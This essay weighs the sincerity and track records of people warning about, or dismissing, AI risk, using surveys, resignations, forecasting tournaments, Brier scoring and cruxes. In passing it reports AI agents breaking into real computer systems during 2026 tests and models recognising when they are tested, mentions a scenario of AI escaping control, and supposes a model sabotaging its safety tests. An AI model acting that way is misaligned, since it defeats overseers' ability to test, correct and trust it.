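People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. In 2023, a survey sent to 18,459 working email addresses received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, according to AI Impacts. Suppose a quarter of researchers are worried, and 30% of them reply but only 10% of the others do. The overall response rate would then be 15%, and half of the replies would come from worried researchers.

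Grace and colleagues tried to check for such a difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2023 round, found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits they could compare, but those did not include the opinions of people who never replied. Critics of the Grace survey can't rely instead on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Its response rate was only 4%, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out.

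Even if only a quarter of researchers are worried, thousands of people with no Anthropic shares take the danger seriously, and theories that the warnings are a company plot don't explain why. Alexander claims that outsiders are *just as* worried as company staff, but he doesn't compare the two groups. In Field's survey, industry employees tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were spreading alarm for profit.

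Alexander's other witnesses are less independent. He cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak about the danger. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who isn't worried. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This is true and relevant, but it is also an argument from motive, the kind of argument his essay was written to oppose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Bengio's estimate of the probability of doom at 20% and LeCun's at less than 0.01%, a difference of at least a factor of 2,000.

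Former employees such as Coxon and Christiano may share a community as well as evidence. Two days after the resignation, Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, argued that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, and that its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions. If he is right, a legislator should give a dozen warnings from that community little more weight than one. He also calls the movement a cult, which adds nothing to his argument. The movement's influence cannot explain the answers of conference authors, most of whom presumably have no connection with it.

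Huang has independent support for part of his view. Karpf, who doesn't sell chips and wants the industry to slow down, also thinks superintelligence is imaginary. The Grace survey doesn't contradict Huang's exact words, since a researcher could put extinction at 10% over the long run and at almost nothing by 2030. "Complete nonsense" is harder to support, because only a few researchers in 2023 gave 0%. Huang has even less support on what to do about the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

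### What the warnings cost

It is easy to claim a belief, so listeners look for a *costly signal*, an act that would be a serious sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. But the size of the sacrifice is a poor guide on its own. As with the spokesman and the campaigner, an act is evidence of sincerity only if sincere people are more likely to do it than insincere people.

Coxon's resignation does well by this standard. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left after four, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the shares and posted the same warning. Leaving early makes more sense for a person who believes the work is reckless and doubts he will be alive in 2031 to spend the money. Mills contrasts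 him with researchers who left Google over safety after years there, presumably with their shares already vested.

The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, though. Karpf predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Coxon also still owns shares in OpenAI, which could rise if his warning makes AI seem powerful and valuable, or collapse if it persuades legislators to stop development. A halt was a real possibility, since Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him at once and promised a bill to pause AI development. Anyone using warnings of extinction to advertise AI was therefore taking a large risk with the product.

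Alexander also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. The loss he risked is evidence that he was sincere, whatever happened to the shares afterwards, because an insincere person with no plans to criticise OpenAI would have signed.

These acts are good evidence of what Coxon and Kokotajlo believe, but only indirect evidence of what Amodei believes. Coxon's testimony is more useful on that point than his actions. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he says the warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives soften their language for the press while expressing fear in private. If this is accurate, it counts directly against the claim that the warnings are hype, because people who exaggerate for effect sound less frightened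 in private than in public.

The largest sacrifice Amodei describes making is the training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage explaining that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

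Others think Anthropic gave up much less. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model's estimate is slightly too low. He wants companies to pause AI research altogether, so he has a motive to find six weeks unimpressive. Readers commenting on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic may have just finished training one set of models and have been about to spend the time and computing power on refining them anyway. One of them also thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to safety problems, in which case Anthropic would have lost little ground to its main rival.

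An insincere chief executive could therefore have announced the same delay with little to lose. He would have risked an employee exposing the sham, but he might also have gained. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes, citing Reuters, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't treat the news as a heavy loss. The announcement would be stronger evidence of sincerity if the embedded evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had been ready to start in November and that it didn't just move the chips to other work on improving capabilities.

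Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. The law he proposes would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland rates the 14-day promise above the training delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept the promise throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

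Karpf thinks that if Amodei really feared catastrophe, he would at least have postponed the stock market listing. But on Amodei's theory, a careful company needs money and a strong position to influence the others. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in front and a 60% chance with somebody else in front, then Anthropic would make everyone less safe by stopping alone. The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right. It also means that Amodei can usually act on his belief by doing much the same as an ambitious businessman would, so his business decisions are weak evidence of whether he holds it.

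The same goes for Huang. He believes that the danger is small and the industry should move fast, and acting on this belief sells chips. Pessimists can prove their sincerity by resigning, but an optimist's belief rarely calls for any sacrifice, so it would be unfair to hold the lack of one against him. Huang came nearest to making one at a conference where President Trump telephoned him on stage and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't adopt the word, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). Declining to echo a president in public carries some risk for a chief executive, though not much. Nvidia would take a bigger risk if it volunteered to share legal liability for disasters that its customers' models cause.

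### Whether the words follow the interest

Dina's article suggests that Huang's position hardened within weeks. At the conference he said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. In the CBS interview he put the risk at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else. If he had reversed himself just as calls for a slowdown began to threaten chip sales, this would be good evidence that his financial interest was influencing what he said.

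Huang's other remarks don't support this. He had called extinction "complete nonsense" in July, two months before the interview. At the conference he said that apocalyptic predictions had no grounding in science, which is compatible with "0%". Dina was also working from an excerpt, as stated in the article, and Hong's report of the interview includes a qualification: "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." So Huang's estimate of the danger doesn't appear to have changed, and both times he made his advice conditional on safety. He stressed speed more in September, but that falls well short of a reversal.

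Huang's steadiness doesn't prove much, because Nvidia's interest was steady too. His response to a change in that interest would reveal more. The interest changed slightly on 28 September, when Nvidia launched a system for stopping AI agents that exceed their authority, part of which runs on Nvidia's own processors. Huang said that society would realise AI's potential "only" if the industry solved safety. He had already called safety concerns legitimate in the CBS interview, and he continued to reject talk of extinction, which weakens the cynical reading that the launch prompted his statement.

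Amodei's incentives changed more. If he had been talking up the danger to sell shares, he had less reason to continue once Anthropic had sold them. But he asked for a law that would let the government block his company's models. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he also wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter. Companies trying to capture their regulators usually want a single set of rules that overrides the states. This is some evidence against both the hype and the capture explanations, although Anthropic still cares about its share price after the listing, and asking for a law is much easier than obeying one.

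Other changes support the critics more. Amodei once said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's safety commitments had "held up pretty well". The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Such a pledge is easy to keep while models are weak, but keeping it could destroy a company's business once they are strong. The removal fits Karpf's prediction that these companies will drop promises when they become inconvenient. Anthropic could answer that halting alone would only give the lead to someone less careful, and Amodei still says the company would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. But outsiders can hold a company to a written pledge more easily than to its chief executive's opinion about what he would do.

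Amodei's change of mind about slowing down is the hardest to interpret. In 2023 OpenAI led the field, and a slowdown would have left Anthropic behind it. In 2026 Anthropic was ahead, so a slowdown might preserve its lead. But the models had also changed enormously since 2023, and the two developments he cites were recent. Anthropic's interests and the evidence had both shifted in favor of a slowdown, so we can't tell which changed his mind. If a competitor overtakes Anthropic and Amodei still wants everyone to slow down, the critics' case will be much weaker.

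### Sincere and possibly wrong

Suppose a legislator decides, after weighing this evidence, that Amodei and Huang both mean what they say. She is probably right about Amodei's worry about AI, and nothing in Huang's record points to deceit. She can stop treating either of them as a hired spokesman. But they still disagree, so at least one of them is mistaken, and she has learned very little about which. Karpf said of the insiders who supported Coxon that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them." The same applies to people who agree with Huang.

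She can learn more about the danger itself from agreement among people with different incentives than from the other tests, provided they reached their views by different routes. She can learn almost nothing about it from personal cost. Coxon's lost shares show how strongly he believes, but people have given up far more for false beliefs.

An early date can also count against a belief in one respect. Amodei was discussing dangerous superintelligence in 2013, years before anyone had built a large language model, so nothing about today's models can have started him worrying. If he would have kept warning however those models turned out, we can learn nothing about them from his warnings, just as we learn nothing about the son from the doting mother's praise. His changed view on slowing down is some evidence that he responds to events, but critics are suspicious of that same change. Huang, by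 contrast, dismissed the risk of extinction in July and again in September, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into real computer systems. Because he has been consistent, he can't be accused of following the market, but we don't know what evidence, if any, would make him worry.

Evaluators can check some of the witnesses' claims without having to trust the witnesses. Coxon told Mills that AI models now know when researchers are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of the work. An outside evaluator with access to the models can check that. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. An evaluator working inside Anthropic can check whether the company has compromised safety, and neither check requires knowing anything about Coxon's shares.

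## Track records of optimists and pessimists

If Amodei and Huang both mean what they say, a listener still has to decide whose judgement to trust. One way is to check how well each side has predicted in the past, which Goldman lists among the evidence a novice can use. Several groups have now scored forecasts about AI. Their scores are good evidence of who foresaw how quickly AI would improve, but much weaker evidence of who can foresee how much harm it will do.

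In this section, an optimist is someone who thinks the danger from AI is low, whatever they expect of the technology. People often use the word for someone who expects AI to advance quickly, but most warnings about AI are based on that same expectation.

### How a forecast is scored

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI system will win a gold medal at a mathematics contest by next summer, another gives 25%, and the system wins. The first scores (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and the second scores (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56. If the system had failed, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.06. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

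A forecaster who says "80%" and is right 80% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.16, and one who says "93%" and is right 93% of the time averages about 0.07. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which uses a version of the score that is twice as large, puts the first forecaster roughly in the middle of the field in a big forecasting tournament and the second very close to the best superforecasters.

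A forecaster's Brier score improves with calibration and with what *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who says "30%" every morning, where it rains three days in ten, averages 0.21. Suppose her neighbour looks at the clouds first. Over 70 days, he says "80%" on 20 mornings, and it rains on 16 of those days. He says "10%" on the other 50, and it rains on 5. Both are calibrated, but he averages a better score of 0.11.

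The result of a single question is weak evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose 10% was the best estimate anyone could have made of the chance of a gold medal. The system would still win one time in ten, and the forecaster who said 10% would then get the worse score despite being the better forecaster. The medal was 2.5 times as likely if 25% was the right figure as if 10% was. A listener who was sure that one of the two figures was right, and thought each equally likely, should now be about 71% confident in the second forecaster. She would still be unwise to ignore the first forecaster from then on.

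More questions help in judging a forecaster only if they test the forecaster's judgment independently. An AI system's results on four different exams depend largely on how fast language models improve, so a forecaster who misjudges that speed will probably get all four wrong.

Forecasts of extinction are the hardest to learn from. Suppose one group puts the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, another puts it at 3%, and humanity survives. Their Brier scores would be about 0.00001 and 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0. Survival would be only 1.03 times as likely on the first group's view as on the second's, so even in 2101 it would give people almost no reason to prefer one group to the other.

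### The tournament of 2022

Those two figures are real and come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and experts on AI or other threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams within their own group, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. Most spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

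The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It couldn't do that for 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring instead, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored better for coming close. It also paid for persuasive written explanations.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. Few people changed their minds over months of argument, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

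In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. They think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their view when they run little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl proposed a similar mechanism for wishful thinking, so the lack of feedback could distort optimists' estimates too.

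The first part of that evidence has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it exceeds human abilities will naturally make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and frightening ones for 2100. The second part counts more against the worried participants, because they were wrong about something the institute could check. But people of all opinions tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

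Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the optimists. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the best fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the expert group contained only five people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that the superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their higher scores may therefore reflect knowledge of one another's opinions more than skill at predicting the future.

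The experts weren't a neutral sample either. According to a passage quoted by readers discussing the institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take such questions seriously.

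Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Participants in the tournament had thought harder about the subject and were probably less affected by the format, but nobody has tested by how much. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He thinks the superforecasters may have known too little, or the experts may have been biased towards high estimates.

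### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance.

Everyone forecast poorly on the four questions about what AI would achieve, and the superforecasters did worse than the others. Three questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

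| What AI achieved | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages are close to the 10% and 25% in the gold medal example. If each figure were a forecast on a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters would score about 0.82 on average and the experts about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for saying "50%" every time. This scoring is harsh for the three tests, because participants were forecasting a number, and even a calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised by how high a number turns out. Still, a calibrated forecaster would not usually be this surprised four times in a row unless the surprises had the same cause. They probably did here, because language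 models improved faster than people expected.

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI partly because they expected more change, but the same expectation made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So we can't conclude from the AI results alone that experts have better judgement, because someone who always expects technology to advance quickly would also have done well on AI.

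The institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that the best forecasters are on their side. A relationship might still exist, because the participants' accuracy scores were so close together that luck could account for much of the ranking. The next set of questions, which resolves in 2030, will provide a better test.

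### Whose forecasts of AI progress were too slow

Later assessments found the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, since what they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

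The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw this progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

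Todd's choice of forecasts could have influenced his conclusion, and he has a stake in it because he argued in early 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030. But he is open about his own errors. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Of the five formal forecasts he scores, three fell within the range he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

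Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy of an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found no overall bias towards expecting progress to be too fast or too slow. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023 in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated AI scores on MATH and other tests. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

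Todd attributes much of his error to uncertainty about one trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Other forecasters may have done the same. If so, their dozens of misses since then are closer to one mistake than to dozens of separate ones, and they may not make it again. Later surveys suggest that they have adjusted. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact from nine months earlier.

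The best-known forecast from the alarmed side overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and then escaping human control. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Although they were grading their own work, their figures are slightly lower than Todd's estimate of 70% to 90%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

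A larger group of worried people did better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey of 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
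| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

If worry about AI made people exaggerate its progress, these forecasts should have been too high. Of the forecasts on the five tests, one was too high, two were too low and two were almost exactly right. Respondents who expected AI to match humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The one large overestimate was of public concern. People who want the public to share their worry may have expected it to do so soon, though Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a low round number.

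The forecasters' suspected motives match only some of these errors. Company leaders erred in the direction that helps them sell AI and attract investors, and the scenario's forecasts erred in the direction that makes its warning more urgent. Both errors were modest. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, so critics would expect him to exaggerate, but he expected slower progress than occurred. The largest errors came from superforecasters, who have no obvious stake in AI. Someone who trusted the group with the least to gain would therefore have relied on the least accurate forecasts of AI progress.

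### Being wrong about speed and being wrong about danger

The tournament offers a way to check an inference a pessimist might draw, that the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction must be far too low because they underestimated AI's progress. After it ended, the institute asked participants how likely extinction would be if, by 2070, cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the economy just as profoundly. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts.

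By their own reckoning, superforecasters who now expect such AI should be several times more worried than they were in 2022, but still much less worried than the experts. The two groups mostly disagreed about what powerful AI would do, and benchmark scores don't show which group was right about that. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, concerned experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% and sceptics put it at 0.12%. They too disagreed about more than the speed of progress.

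The pessimist could reply that 2070 is a generous deadline. People would have much less time to prepare if AI replaced human labour in 2030 than if it did so in 2069, and the superforecasters might have given more than 1% if the institute had asked about 2030. This is a fair point, but it depends on an argument about preparation, which the superforecasters' record on mathematics tests doesn't support.

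### Forecasts of harm

The most important evidence would be a record of forecasts about harm, such as misuse, accidents and AI systems acting against instructions. Few people have made such forecasts in a form that anyone can score. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades famous predictions, listed twelve in August 2026. All twelve concern what AI will be able to do or how widely people will use it, and none concerns misuse or misbehaviour.

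*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that questions in forecasting tournaments have to be specific, with a deadline and a clearly verifiable answer, and that real situations are messier. A question about a test score is easy to settle because a company publishes the number on a certain day. If a criminal uses a chatbot while planning an attack, people can argue for years about whether the chatbot made any difference.

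OpenAI rated how dangerous its models' abilities were, and a survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked whether some of those ratings would rise during 2025. The mostly worried respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and 65% that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The respondents' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average about 0.26, so they did roughly as well as someone who said 50% each time.

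That is a mediocre result, but the errors don't look like those of people who exaggerate danger. The biggest was that many respondents hadn't expected models to give people with little training meaningful help in making such weapons. Epoch AI adds that in another study, superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated the same kind of help. People from both camps therefore missed a development that makes AI more dangerous. However, three questions are very few. OpenAI also decides its own ratings, and a rating describes what a model could help someone do, not harm anyone has suffered.

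On jobs, the reassuring forecasts have done better so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. Geoffrey Hinton made the alarming jobs forecast that critics quote most often. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Between 2014 and 2023 the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, and the Ledger marks his prediction as missed. But the Ledger tested whether demand for radiologists fell, while Hinton's words were about how well AI would read scans. A grader who compared AI with radiologists at reading scans might have reached a different verdict on that part of the claim.

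We can learn little about danger from the Ledger's other settled predictions. Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 came true, but he made it in a wager against Christiano, who also takes the danger seriously. Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI all predicted more AI progress by 2025 than occurred. LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is about a decade away has not been settled.

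Some named people have made dated forecasts of catastrophe, but we will learn little from the outcomes. Huang gave a 0% chance of the world ending by 2030. If it doesn't end, he will get a perfect score, but the tournament's AI experts will do almost as well, because in 2022 they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%. Hubinger gave a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. If humanity survives the decade, that will count slightly against him, because he thought survival was more likely.

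In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests. People who had warned for years that AI would act outside its instructions could reasonably count this as a correct prediction, but we can't score a warning that has no date or probability. Optimists could say that they had never ruled out incidents like this, and that nobody died. If both sides had written down in 2024 how likely such a break-in was within two years, and how much damage it would do, we would now know something about how well they judge danger.

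Many of the tournament's arguments could have become forecasts of this kind. According to Hadshar, some teams argued that nobody would give AI control of critical systems because the risk would be obvious, while others argued that people would because AI would be so much more efficient. With a list of critical systems and a deadline, each side could have given a probability, and someone could have checked their forecasts without waiting for a catastrophe.

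### The argument from past false alarms

Many people judge the alarm about AI by the record of earlier alarms. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, used Hinton's mistake about radiologists as a lesson about fears of AI. Others cite overpopulation or global cooling. Each example is meant to suggest that because the predicted trouble didn't come then, it won't come this time.

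Alexander criticises this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after reading a long discussion of how people once feared coffee. He objects that anyone can choose examples that point the other way. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin, and many died. When someone goes looking for a false alarm and finds one, a listener learns only that there has been at least one, which she already knew. As with the report of three heads from ten coin flips, she needs to know how the speaker picked the examples. Alexander adds that coffee is a poor example anyway, because kings feared revolution would start in coffee houses, and in some of them it did.

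Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But experts have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. Anyone who cites Marcus's "pure fantasy" as proof that sceptics about AI are always wrong makes the same mistake.

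The argument is much better if it relies on a base rate, which is how often something happens across a class of similar cases. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that in Tetlock's early research, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when they predicted changes of leader, policy or economic conditions. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Someone who responds to every new alarm with "probably not" is therefore using a method that often beats more sophisticated ones.

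To use it properly here, an optimist would have to define the class before looking at the results. For example, she could list every case in which a substantial share of the specialists in a technology gave it at least a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, then count how many of those catastrophes happened. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown false alarms to be more common than ignored dangers, and suspects that showing this may be impossible in principle. A narrow class makes the count easier but may contain very few cases, while most cases in a class broad enough to include every moral panic about novels and video games have little in common with AI.

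Even a favourable count wouldn't bring the risk down to zero. After *n* warnings in a row have failed, a formula from the mathematician Laplace gives the next one a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of coming true. If the list contained 48 serious warnings and none had come true, the chance for the next would be 1 in 50, or 2%. That is low enough to be reassuring, but still more than five times the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI. Specific evidence about AI should then move the 2% up or down. The tournament shows why this step matters. Predicting no change did well there partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, but it would have failed badly on the AI tests.

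Extinction creates a further problem, because nobody would survive to see a forecast of it come true. If each of a hundred planets had a 20% chance of losing all its inhabitants in any century, about eleven would still be inhabited after ten centuries. Those eleven planets would have been extremely dangerous throughout, but their historians would find that every past forecast of extinction had been a false alarm, just as historians on safe planets would.

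An optimist could answer that an inhabited planet is more likely to be a safe one, since all hundred safe planets still have inhabitants and only eleven of the dangerous ones do. Philosophers disagree about whether people may count their own survival as evidence, given that they couldn't have observed anything else. If they may not, the record of failed extinction forecasts gives no reason for reassurance. It gives no reason for alarm either, because the pessimist's objection is an undercutting defeater, which removes the record's support for safety without providing evidence of danger.

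Smaller disasters, like those in Tetlock's current project, avoid the problem. Alexander notes that prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true, as with the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A technology capable of killing everyone would probably cause some lesser disasters first, unless its first serious failure killed everyone.

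## Stated cruxes: what would change each side's mind

Someone who forecasts extinction can say in advance which lesser events would raise or lower their forecast, even though nobody can score the forecast itself. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger dispute, and asking for one helps to show whether a belief depends on evidence. An engineer who wants AI to be safe and a campaigner who wants to be proved right can both explain away almost any test result once they have seen it, but this is much harder if they have already written down what the result would mean.

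### What a crux commits a person to

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that testers will catch a model sabotaging its own safety tests within two years, and says this would raise her estimate to 40%. Without perhaps noticing, she has also said what she must think if the testers catch nothing. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

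*20% = (30% × 40%) + (70% × new estimate if nothing happens)*

The first part is 12%, which leaves 8% for the second. If two years pass without sabotage, she must lower her estimate to 8% divided by 70%, or about 11%.

If she plans to stay at 20% in that case, her future estimates average 26%. This is inconsistent, because if she expects her estimate to rise on average before she has seen any evidence, it should already be higher. An optimist makes the same mistake if a clean safety test would make him more confident but a failed one would leave his confidence unchanged.

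The fall can be very small if the event was unlikely. If the researcher had given sabotage a 1% chance and said it would raise her estimate to 90%, its absence would lower her estimate only from 20% to 19.3%. Someone who says "nothing happened, and I haven't changed my mind" can therefore be honest. But someone can also easily look open-minded by naming a dramatic event they are sure won't happen soon. A listener should ask how likely the speaker thinks the event is, as well as how much it would change their mind.

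Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. Anyone who means that literally can't have a crux, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Yampolskiy's 99.99% can change, but bringing it down to 50% would take evidence that is 9,999 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous.

### An attempt to find the cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to look for cruxes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The project followed the institute's 2022 tournament, in which months of argument changed few minds.

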